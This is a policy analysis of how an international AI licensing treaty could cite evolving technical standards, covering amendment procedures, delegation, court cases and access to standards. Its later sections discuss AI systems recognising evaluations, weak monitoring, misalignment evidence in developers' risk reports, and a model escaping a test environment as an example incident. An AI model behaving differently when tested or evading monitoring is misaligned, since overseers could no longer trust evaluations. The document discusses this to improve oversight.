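| Procedure | Time until the revision binds states | What stops it for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Undated reference | None, unless the treaty allows time to adjust | Only a change to the treaty |
| Anti-doping list | About 90 days, plus UNESCO's handling time | 14 parties object |
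| ICAO standard | At least three months | 11 parties disapprove |
| MARPOL annex | At least 16 months | 7 parties object, or parties with half of the world's tonnage |
| Ratified amendment | No limit; nine years in the IMO example | 7 parties fail to accept |

AI can change a great deal in the time the slower procedures take. When Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert-level questions from many disciplines, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The newer model used tools, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the rise is still large.

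A MARPOL proposal takes at least 22 months to go from circulation to legal effect. If a government had proposed in January 2025 that any model scoring above 50% should need extra safeguards, the rule would have taken effect, at the earliest, just as Anthropic released a model that scored well above that threshold.

A quick treaty procedure is little help if the standards body is slow. ISO reviews a published standard about every five years. At each review, national standards bodies vote on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. A revision can take about as long as a new standard. If the committee behind Standard F waited for its regular review, an edition published in 2028 would come up for review in 2033, and its replacement might appear in 2036. The difference between a 90-day treaty procedure and a 16-month one is small compared with those eight years.

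ISO committees can start a revision early, and an AI committee probably would, but the treaty's parties could not order it to. Following the example of WADA's yearly list, the parties could decide in advance to refer to a standard only if the body that writes it commits to reviewing it every year.

### A revision that weakens the standard

A fast procedure puts bad revisions into effect as quickly as good ones. Suppose a new edition of Standard F drops four of its ten tests. Under an undated reference, the minimum falls to six tests for all 20 parties as soon as the edition is published. Arcadia can still require all ten, but Ruritania can now license its developer after six without breaking the treaty.

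Arcadia would need six allies to block the new edition under MARPOL's threshold for the number of objectors, and thirteen under the anti-doping convention's. Opting out would not help, because Arcadia would keep the old minimum while Ruritania could still use the new one.

The parties could let new tests take effect tacitly but require a vote to remove one. However, many revisions both add and remove tests. If a committee replaced four crude tests with one better test, governments might disagree about whether the standard had become weaker. Developers would also have to keep running obsolete tests until the parties voted to remove them.

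### A standard withdrawn without replacement

ISO's members may also withdraw a standard, perhaps because its tests no longer work and nobody has agreed on better ones. A dated reference to the standard would still work, since the old text still exists, but no committee would correct the text's mistakes.

An undated reference would be harder to apply, because there would be no current edition. If the treaty allowed licences only for models tested to Standard F, then on a strict reading no developer could get a licence. On a looser reading, the testing requirement would lapse and Ruritania could license any developer.

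A court might be able to help if another organisation had taken over the work. Binder notes that good faith sometimes allows a reading that goes beyond a treaty's literal words. For example, Russia took over the Soviet Union's seat on the UN Security Council without any change to the wording of the UN Charter. A judge might similarly accept that "Standard F" now meant its successor under another name. If there were no successor, the judge would have to invent the criteria, which goes well beyond interpretation. The parties could avoid the problem by adding a sentence that keeps the last edition in force until they choose a replacement.

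### States on different editions

The shipping, aviation and anti-doping treaties all let a state keep the old text when the others adopt a new one. How long the difference lasts depends partly on whether a revision replaces the whole text or only parts of it. WADA issues a complete list each time, so a state that refuses one year's list and accepts the next is up to date again. MARPOL's amendments usually change particular rules, so a state that refuses one may still not be bound by it after accepting all the later ones. An AI treaty would be easier to follow if each revision replaced the whole set of criteria.

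A ban on opting out would keep all parties on the same edition, but some states might then leave the treaty. A party to the anti-doping convention can withdraw on little more than six months' notice. A time limit on opt-outs may be a better compromise. If Ruritania could keep edition 1 for at most a year, its parliament would have time to act, and its developer would gain only a brief advantage over competitors abroad.

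### Licences granted under the old edition

Parties also need to decide how a new edition affects models that already have a licence. In shipping, MARPOL limits new structural requirements to ships whose owners sign the building contract on or after the date the amendment takes effect, unless the amendment provides otherwise. Rebuilding an existing hull would be very expensive, and the owner followed the rules of the time. Existing ships must still follow new rules on how crews operate them, which are easier to adopt.

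The same distinction makes sense for AI. Edition 2 of Standard F adds tests at intervals during training, which a developer cannot run on a finished model. But a developer can run a new test for cyber capabilities on a model already in use. The treaty could exempt existing models from the tests during training and give their developers, say, six months to run the other new tests.

An exemption would encourage developers to start training just before the new edition took effect. Regulators could limit this by making licences expire after a year or two, which would be less of a burden than it sounds because developers replace their leading models so often. Expiry would do little about models whose weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download. If a new test showed such a model was dangerous, the regulator could withdraw its licence, but people who already had copies could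 keep running them.

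## State consent, delegation and public access to the text

A state that ratifies a treaty with an undated reference agrees to follow texts that nobody has written yet. Suppose Arcadia's parliament approves an AI treaty in 2028 after reading edition 1 of Standard F, which contains ten tests. By 2038 the standard might contain forty tests and require developers to let inspectors into their laboratories, without the parliament having voted on either change. The organisation that wrote the new requirements might not have any governments as members.

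International law normally binds a state only to what it has accepted, so critics can argue that Arcadia never consented to the later editions. They can also object on domestic grounds that Arcadia's parliament would have had no say in the new tests, even if its diplomats had known about them and welcomed them.

### Consent in advance

The usual reply, which Franckx gave for the law of the sea, is that the state consented to a way of making rules. Parliaments do something similar at home when they let a minister write detailed regulations. But a parliament can take that power back by passing another law, whereas it cannot amend a treaty alone.

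Advance consent is most convincing when the parliament could foresee what kind of rules would follow. Arcadia's parliament could expect more tests for dangerous capabilities, so it probably accepted an increase from ten tests to forty. It is less clear that it accepted inspections inside laboratories, and a test of a model's political opinions would be well outside what it agreed to. After the hormones ruling, an AI treaty would need clear words to make Standard F binding, and those words could also set limits. For example, the treaty could give Standard F legal effect only where the standard describes how to measure the dangerous capabilities listed in the treaty.

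Defenders can also point to a state's right to object to a new edition or leave the treaty, but this right may protect states less than it appears to. Bevilacqua's *Global food safety regulation and the interplay between global standards* describes a dispute that began in 2012, when the United States challenged India's ban on various American farm products. India had imposed the ban because of bird flu, but an international animal-health standard treated the same kinds of products as safe. India was not formally obliged to follow the standard, but it lost the dispute under WTO law because it could not produce the scientific evidence needed to justify stricter rules.

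The EC could withstand the trade retaliation that followed its hormone ban, but a poorer exporter might not be able to. Ruritania could face similar pressure if it opted out of edition 2 of Standard F, because other parties might refuse to recognise its licences or to sell it AI chips.

But the parties to an AI treaty would have good reason not to make it easy for a state to refuse a standard, because a badly tested model can do harm outside the country that licensed it.

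### Legitimacy from expertise and results

Another defence rests on results rather than consent. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished "input" legitimacy, which comes from people's part in a decision, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems well. Few airline passengers could name a member of ICAO's council, but most accept ICAO's safety rules because flying is very safe.

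Aviation regulators can compare accident rates before and after a rule changes. An AI standard would have no such record at first. Five years without an AI catastrophe could mean that the tests prevented one or that there was little danger in those years. The argument from expertise is better, but it covers only how to test a model, not how much risk a population should accept.

Bevilacqua proposes making global standards more legitimate through common principles and procedural guarantees, while leaving national regulators considerable discretion. This approach suits food safety, but a licensing duty is meant to set a minimum, so regulators could be free to add tests but not to drop them.

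### Fixed editions in American regulations

A US federal agency cannot write "Standard F, as revised from time to time" into its regulations. The rules on incorporation by reference (1 CFR part 51) come from the office of the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. An agency may incorporate only the edition that the office's director has approved, which excludes later revisions. The agency must identify that edition in the regulation, summarise the standard and explain how the people affected can obtain it. An outside body therefore cannot change a federal regulation just by publishing a new edition of its standard.

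If the United States joined a treaty with an undated reference, a new edition would normally reach American developers in five steps:

1. The standards body publishes edition 2, and the treaty obliges the United States to apply it.
2. The licensing agency compares the editions and proposes a new regulation.
3. Companies and the public comment on the proposal.
4. The agency responds to the main comments and issues a final regulation that names edition 2.
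5. Developers must run the new tests from the date in the regulation.

This often takes more than a year, and an agency that disliked edition 2 might never finish. The United States would be in breach of the treaty the whole time unless the parties had agreed on a grace period.

Part 51 restricts agencies but not Congress, so a statute could adopt future editions directly. Developers would probably argue in court, however, that Congress had handed its legislative power to a private body. The arrangement is easier to defend if an agency reviews each edition. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates the figures and a federal agency makes the final decision.

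Under Australia's Legislation Act 2003, a regulation may refer to an outside standard as it stands when the regulation takes effect. It can generally refer to later editions only if parliament has allowed this in the act that gives the minister power to regulate. Australia could therefore apply an undated reference fairly easily, as long as the licensing act included that permission.

### Decisions taken after ratification

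In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, considered treaty criteria that change after the Senate's consent. In 1988 the Senate had approved the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. In 1997 the protocol's parties agreed that developed countries would stop producing and consuming methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil, by 2005. They made an exception for "critical uses", which they would approve at later meetings.

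In March 2004 the parties approved 8,942 metric tons for American critical uses in 2005. Up to 7,659 tons could be newly produced or imported, and the remaining 1,283 would come from existing stocks. They also said each country should take its available stocks into account. An earlier decision allowed new production only if stocks were insufficient and users had taken every feasible step to reduce their needs.

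The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised all 7,659 tons, although American stocks appeared to be at least as large as the whole year's allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued.

NRDC first had to show that the regulation might harm its members. The EPA's expert put the lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the regulation at 1 in 129,000, and an industry expert put it at 1 in 200,000. The judges inferred that two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would develop skin cancer because of the regulation, which was enough for the case to proceed. A group challenging a lax AI licence would struggle to produce a comparable estimate.

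NRDC still lost, because the judges held that the parties' later decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act, which allowed exemptions only if they were consistent with the protocol. Judge Raymond Randolph reasoned that if the decisions were law, Congress would have either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. The court avoided this constitutional problem by reading the exception as an "agreement to agree". This made the later decisions political commitments, which governments could enforce through negotiation but not in American courts.

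The EPA had described the decisions as interpretations of the protocol. Randolph replied that the protocol contained no conditions for critical uses, so there was nothing to interpret. He compared the decisions to a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit that the parties to a fuel-saving treaty agreed on after ratification, and said nobody would regard that limit as American law. He also noted that the other parties had not started the protocol's non-compliance procedure against the United States.

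The international law blog post *NRDC v. EPA* (Opinio Juris, 2006) noted within days how much attention the constitutional passage was getting. But the court did not hold that Congress can never delegate to an international body. Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, called the holding "precise and limited". He also left open whether American courts must follow international tribunal judgments that the United States has promised to comply with. The Supreme Court ruled in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not enforceable in American courts without legislation.

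### What the case means for changing licensing criteria

Suppose the Senate consents to the AI treaty and Congress passes a law requiring licences to be "consistent with" it. The standards body then publishes edition 2 of Standard F, but the American regulator keeps using edition 1. Under the reasoning in NRDC's case, a safety group probably could not get a court to order the tests in edition 2. Its claim would be even weaker than NRDC's, because 189 governments had agreed to the methyl bromide decisions, while edition 2 might come from a private organisation. Other countries could still accuse the United States of breaking the treaty.

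Drafters could improve the group's chances by writing more of the duty into the treaty itself. A duty to "test for dangerous cyber capabilities during and after training" would give a court some words to interpret, and Standard F might help explain them. By contrast, a duty to "apply such tests as the standards body may adopt" looks much more like an agreement to agree.

Congress could also refer expressly to later changes. The Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol to include "adjustments", which the parties can make without ratification. NRDC and the EPA agreed that the critical-use decisions were not adjustments, so the judges did not have to decide whether a court could enforce an adjustment. An AI licensing law could cover new editions in the same way, but this would raise the constitutional question the judges avoided.

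Congress was more cautious about methyl bromide itself. After the parties set the 2005 deadline, Congress told the EPA to follow the phase-out schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998", which is a dated reference. A safer law for AI would require the regulator to propose adopting each new edition within, say, six months and to explain publicly any decision not to adopt it. The treaty would need a grace period long enough for that process.

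### Standards that people must pay to read

Many standards bodies hold copyright in their standards and sell copies to help pay for their work. An ISO standard often costs more than 100 Swiss francs, and it may cite others that the reader also has to buy. The expense is trivial for a frontier AI developer but matters more to a researcher who suspects that a licensed model should have failed its assessment, or to a small country deciding whether to ratify.

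The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with this problem in several cases about harmonised standards, which private bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the related EU law. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) concerned a Dublin building damaged by faulty crushed stone. The court held that it could interpret the European standard for the stone because harmonised standards have legal effects and are "part of the law of the Union", as johansen.se's *When the technical meets the political* recounts.

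Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, relied on that ruling in 2018 when they asked the Commission for four standards linked to EU law on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused in order to protect CEN's copyright, according to *Is it really all about the money*, a journal article on the case. A lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned it, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards form part of EU law (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The European harmonised technical standards on the safety of toys*, 2024).

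The judges did not decide whether copyright in the standards was valid. CEN and CENELEC maintained that it was valid and that people who obtained a standard might still not be free to copy it. Euronews (2024) reported that lawyers for the two groups predicted "a full reset" of European standardisation.

### The cigarette ruling of April 2026

A Dutch case is a closer parallel to an AI treaty because it concerned a law that referred directly to ISO standards. An EU directive limits how much tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide cigarettes can emit and requires laboratories to measure them by ISO methods, which the EU never published. A foundation that campaigns against youth smoking asked the Dutch authorities to check filter cigarettes. A Rotterdam court later agreed that the ISO method did not properly account for smokers blocking part of the filter.

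In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that the unpublished standards could not bind the general public but could bind companies with access to them (Debrecen Sun, *Filter cigarettes*). In April 2026 it held that the foundation must have access that is "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". The EU must bear the cost (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026). But the foundation had seen the standards, so it could not use the lack of publication to demand another method.

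An AI safety group could end up in the same position. It could read Standard F and show that a test missed a real danger, but access alone would not make the regulator use a better test.

American law provides weaker rights of access. Part 51 requires a standard to be "reasonably available", and in 2014 the Office of the Federal Register declined to interpret this as requiring free online access. In 2023, however, the D.C. Circuit held that Public.Resource.Org could post standards incorporated into law on its website without charge, because this was fair use under copyright law.

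### ISO and IEC against the Commission

After the 2024 ruling, Europe's national standards bodies gradually opened websites where people can read certain harmonised standards for free, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. Some of these standards are based on ISO and IEC texts. On 6 December 2024, ISO and IEC asked an EU court to annul the Commission's decision on access. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025) lists among their complaints that the Commission had not consulted them, had not considered whether the public interest in reading European standards extended to international ones, and had not assessed the effect on international relations. No ruling appears to have been published by early December 2026.

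Much of the dispute is about money. Kommerskollegium, Sweden's trade agency, explains in *Uncertainty in standardisation* that the Commission understood the 2024 ruling to require free access to standards without compensation for the standards bodies. The agency considers this a threat to the standardisation system's finances.

The cigarette ruling probably helps both sides. It weakens the argument that international standards deserve different treatment, since the standards in that case came directly from ISO. But it supports the demand for compensation, because the EU has to bear the cost of free access, particularly when a standard is under copyright. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and noted that it again left copyright untouched. New legislation may settle some of this. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) lists access to harmonised standards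 among the problems behind the Commission's recent proposal for a new standardisation law.

The parties to an AI treaty could avoid a similar lawsuit by agreeing on a payment for public access before they refer to a standard. Without that payment, a standards body that lost its sales income might depend even more on the companies that supply its experts. Anyone should be able to read the test method and the pass mark, but regulators would need to keep secret any test questions that are dangerous or that developers could train a model to answer.

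### Countries with little part in the drafting

Free access to a standard gives a country no influence over its contents. In *A Look Behind the Mirror*, a 2007 article on trade law, Kurtz writes that a developing country may have to invest heavily in new institutions before its food exports can meet an international standard, while the WTO agreements offer "largely aspirational" promises of help. Kurtz argues that better help would solve only part of the problem, because it would let poorer countries follow standards but not shape them. The expert-driven procedures of Codex and ISO can sideline these countries, and WTO law then defers to the resulting standards.

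A licensing duty would distribute the costs differently. A country without frontier developers could comply at first by banning unlicensed training and tracking its large data centres. It would need the capacity to assess a model only when somebody applied for a licence, and the treaty could let it use another party's regulator for this.

Its lack of influence would be harder to fix. A local company that later reached the frontier would face criteria written largely by foreign competitors. The tests might also miss dangers that appear only in languages nobody on the committee speaks.

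Until 2015, the Codex trust fund mainly paid for officials from poorer countries to attend Codex meetings. Since 2016, it has concentrated on multi-year projects that strengthen a country's own work on food standards. The change makes sense, because a delegate who arrives without data or an agreed national position can contribute little.

For AI, preparing well would require computing power, access to models and engineers who can run evaluations, all of which cost far more than air fares. Few poorer countries could build this capacity alone, so a fund might do better to pay for shared regional testing centres. Staff at these centres could then show a committee that one of the ten tests failed in Swahili or Bengali, evidence that would be harder to dismiss than a written comment.

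## Whether existing AI standards could serve as licensing criteria

Standard F is hypothetical, so negotiators would need a real document to replace it. A regulator deciding whether to license a frontier model would plausibly want evidence on six subjects: the model's dangerous capabilities, the security of its weights, safeguards against misuse, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), incident reporting, and the company's internal governance. ISO and IEC have a usable standard for internal governance, but they appear to have nothing that a regulator could turn into a pass-or-fail test for dangerous capabilities or misalignment, the subjects that bear most directly on catastrophic harm.

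| Licensing criterion | International standard | What a regulator could use now |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | None | Industry and government guidance on running tests, with no agreed pass mark |
| Security of model weights | Published, but general | ISO/IEC 27001, on information security in any organisation |
| Safeguards against misuse | In draft | Draft ISO/IEC guidance on generative AI risks, and draft US guidance |
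| Evidence about misalignment | None | Developers' own risk reports, and outside reviews of them |
| Incident reporting | Partial | A control in ISO/IEC 42001 on telling users about incidents |
| Internal governance | Published | ISO/IEC 42001, with guidance in ISO/IEC 23894 and 42005 |

The EU has its own documents for the AI Act, chiefly the quality-management standard EN 18286 and a code of practice for general-purpose models.

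Even where a standard exists, it may be too general. A developer can meet ISO/IEC 27001 without being able to stop a foreign intelligence service from copying its model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels that come closer to a licensing criterion. Each level is defined by the attackers a developer should be able to stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. But RAND is not a standards body, so a treaty that cited the levels would need its own procedure for revising them.

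The control on incidents is similarly narrow. It covers a company's plan for telling users of its AI system about incidents, but a licensing regulator would also want to hear about incidents that happen before a model has any users, such as the model breaking out of a test environment.

### How certification to ISO/IEC 42001 works

ISO and IEC published 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routine checks through which an organisation controls its work on AI. A company that wants to meet it has to do roughly the following:

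1. Decide which activities and AI systems the management system covers.
2. Adopt an AI policy and make named people responsible for it.
3. Set its own criteria for acceptable risk, assess its systems against them, and decide how to treat the risks it finds.
4. Compare those decisions with a list of 38 controls in an annex, and justify in writing any that it leaves out.
5. Assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society.
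6. Audit itself, report the results to senior managers and correct what has gone wrong.

ISO does not issue certificates, so the company hires a certification body. That body's auditors examine the company's documents, then visit to see whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets out what the certifiers must be able to do, including how much their auditors must know about AI.

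Suppose Ruritania's developer has trained a model that can break into a hospital's computer network without human help. Its managers accept a risk if customers have promised in writing not to misuse the product. Staff record that the model could shut down a hospital and that the customers have signed, and the managers approve the release. An auditor could fault the company for a missing record, an unqualified assessor or a breach of Ruritanian law, and might also ask whether such a weak rule fits the company's own AI policy. But the standard sets no level of hacking ability at which the model must stay off the market, so Arcadia's developer could hold the same certificate while refusing to release any model of this kind.

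ISO/IEC 42001 sets no capability limits, which is normal for a management-system standard. ISO 14001, the environmental equivalent, sets no emission limits, and governments put those in permits. An AI regulator could similarly require ISO/IEC 42001 certification as evidence of good internal governance and set the capability limits itself. It would also have to specify what the certificate covers, because a company could otherwise certify its chatbot business and leave out the research division that trains new models.

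### Guidance written as recommendations

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts ISO's general advice on risk management to AI, and ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) explains when to assess an AI system's impact, whom to involve and what to record. Both are guidance, written as recommendations ("should" in ISO's drafting rules) rather than requirements ("shall"), so a company cannot fail them in the way it could fail requirements.

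Standards written as recommendations, such as ISO/IEC 23894, are awkward to cite in a licensing duty. If a treaty obliged developers to "conform to" ISO/IEC 23894, a developer that had considered a recommendation and rejected it could argue that it had used the guidance as intended. A national law could declare that every "should" counts as a "shall", but the committee chose its wording on the assumption that readers could depart from it, so some of the advice would probably make a poor rule.

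The generative AI guidance that China and other countries are drafting will probably have the same weakness. The topics it reportedly covers matter for misuse and security, but they would not help a regulator decide whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

### The Oxford interviews

More time may not fill these gaps. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a 2025 Oxford study. Some wrote standards for the traditional bodies, some worked for rival organisations such as industry consortia, and others used standards in government or business. Roberts and Ziosi wanted this range because people who write standards have an interest in seeing more of them. The study's test case was bias in large language models, which power chatbots.

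The interviewees generally thought that standards could help, and credited the traditional bodies with a strong reputation among governments and companies. They also described four difficulties:

- Adoption was low. Some companies had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, but this was an exception, and many felt overwhelmed by overlapping documents from standards bodies, consortia and government institutes.
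- Committees that are used to measurements struggled with questions of value. One interviewee noted that applying an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination, which compares groups' selection rates, would be illegal in the UK.
- Newcomers found it hard to take part. One interviewee thought it took over 18 months to become comfortable with the process, and attempts to include more people had slowed the work because new members reopened questions that were nearly settled.
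- The technology moved too fast. Most existing methods for reducing bias suit systems that sort people into categories, such as accepted and rejected job applicants. A language model produces text, and experts do not agree on what would make its output fair.

A licensing duty would remove the adoption problem by making the standard compulsory. The interviewees also worried that a certificate for a language model may lose its value soon after it is issued because developers keep changing the model, and a licensing duty would not help with that. They thought it might be better to certify the organisation, as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

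Roberts and Ziosi do not present bias as representative of other AI problems, and it differs from the dangers a frontier licence would address. Judging whether a model can exploit a software flaw depends much less on values than judging whether its answers are fair. But researchers had studied bias for years before language models complicated the problem. Tests for newer dangers have less research behind them, so speed would probably be a bigger obstacle for licensing criteria than it was in the study.

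Roberts and Ziosi recommend that ISO and similar bodies write general rules for "trailing-edge" problems, which experts understand fairly well, and that consortia and safety institutes write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" ones. For example, a standard might require a developer to evaluate its model, and MLCommons, an engineering consortium, might supply the benchmark. Shipping containers need no separate specification, because a standard that gives their dimensions and required strength is enough to build and test them.

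They considered replacing the traditional bodies, as engineers did when the Internet Engineering Task Force overtook ISO in setting internet standards. They rejected the idea because companies needed common standards for their internet products to connect, but have less incentive to agree on costly rules that protect other people. They also doubted that ISO should speed up its procedures, because this could weaken the consensus that gives its standards their authority and would still leave it slower than a consortium.

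The division of labour is sensible, but in a treaty it would create a reference inside a reference. Suppose Standard F required developers to use "the current test methods of a recognised safety institute". The institute could then change the licensing criteria without a vote by ISO's members or the treaty's parties. The parties' right to object to a new edition of Standard F would be of little use unless it also covered the institute's test methods.

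### Safety institutes and NIST as authors

Government safety institutes are well placed to write the detailed specifications. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, points out that they combine technical staff with government authority and, unlike ISO, do not depend on income from selling standards. Fort compares three groups in which they could work. One is the Seoul group, made up of the ten countries and the EU that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul in 2024.

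| Group | Ability to keep up with AI | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul group | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the rest of the Seoul group | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries, as in ISO and IEC's AI committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work inside |

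The global group's low score for expertise seems harsh, since the United States and China both belong to ISO and IEC's committee. A more serious problem is that Fort assigns safety thresholds, the most consequential part of a licence, to the group with the least legitimacy. A treaty that included China could hardly adopt limits that China had no part in writing. Incident response plans may be a more realistic place to start, because governments would want to hear about each other's accidents however much they disagreed about acceptable risk.

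In 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, listed shared testing practices and plans for incident response and recovery among the topics that were urgent and ready for standards. It left methods for explaining a model's internal workings off that list because it thought they needed more scientific groundwork.

NIST has since drafted its own guidance on the misuse of powerful models (January 2025) and on automated benchmark tests of language models (January 2026). Such documents could reach ISO through NIST's "zero drafts", early versions of standards that outsiders can help write before a committee takes over. Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes had weak links with ISO and IEC's AI committee, although MLCommons had a formal liaison with it.

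Companies have written some of the most specific guidance on dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes in a technical report a way to test whether a model would help with a biological attack. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with access to the model and some without. The testers then measure how much the model raises the success rate.

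A standards committee could settle much of this procedure, including how to choose the novices, how long they get and how many take part. The number of novices matters because small groups give imprecise results. Suppose 10 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 25 of 100 succeed with it. The measured increase is 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 25 points. If governments refused a licence above 10 points, the test could not show with confidence whether the model exceeded that limit. At present developers set such limits themselves, in safety frameworks that specify which capabilities would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards.

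### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

The evidence on misalignment is less mature still. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe, unknown misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It supports this claim with four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. Each line on its own makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

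The combined conclusion can be stronger than any of its parts if the lines of evidence are largely independent, but it is overstated if one flaw affects several of them. The report acknowledges one possible flaw of this kind, that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had raised the same problem in March when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage.

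In October, three METR researchers examined Anthropic's argument (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also suggested to them that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

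A regulator could license a model on the grounds that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, but the model's weakness would be no evidence that its more capable successor is safe.

The terms of the review would not suit licensing either. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, though it did neither. A treaty would still need assessors whose findings the applicant could not block.

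Deeper access does not always give a clear answer. In November, METR published two documents based on extensive non-public data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it was "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a licence had depended on such a threshold, the regulator could not have told whether the developer had complied.

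METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains some of the difficulty. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had already concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research (METR (2026)). In November 2026, another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)), warned that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

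Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, believes that the industry will probably need shared technical standards, enforced internationally, to keep the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. But in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the industry lacks the basic prerequisites for discussing them. Developers' claims are often too imprecise to prove or disprove, and good scores on alignment tests may show only that training taught a model to do well on those tests. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, instead of checking the claims that companies choose to make.

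On this view, a treaty that named a misalignment standard today would require a committee to settle a question that researchers cannot answer. The treaty could more safely require developers to publish their evidence in a common format, which a future committee could also use to write a standard.

### Perplexity as a common measure

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a simpler measure. On 22 November 2026 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested comparing models by perplexity, which he hoped would "inform shared safety standards" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and offered perplexity as a possible measure.

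A language model first learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model then predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and one that gave each a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report its natural logarithm, called the loss, which would be about 1.39 and 0.69 in these cases. OpenAI measured its models' loss on its internal source code, and GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity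 messen* (2026).

Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as a licensing threshold, because more efficient pretraining does not make a perplexity threshold outdated. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity for much the same reason. The milestones are harder to define, because they would depend on the kind of evidence about monitoring and misalignment that METR found inadequate.

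Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but gave three reasons why loss is a poor basis for a limit.

Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A loss limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

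Kaplan also thinks a developer could game the measure with almost no effort, by changing how it trains a model to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

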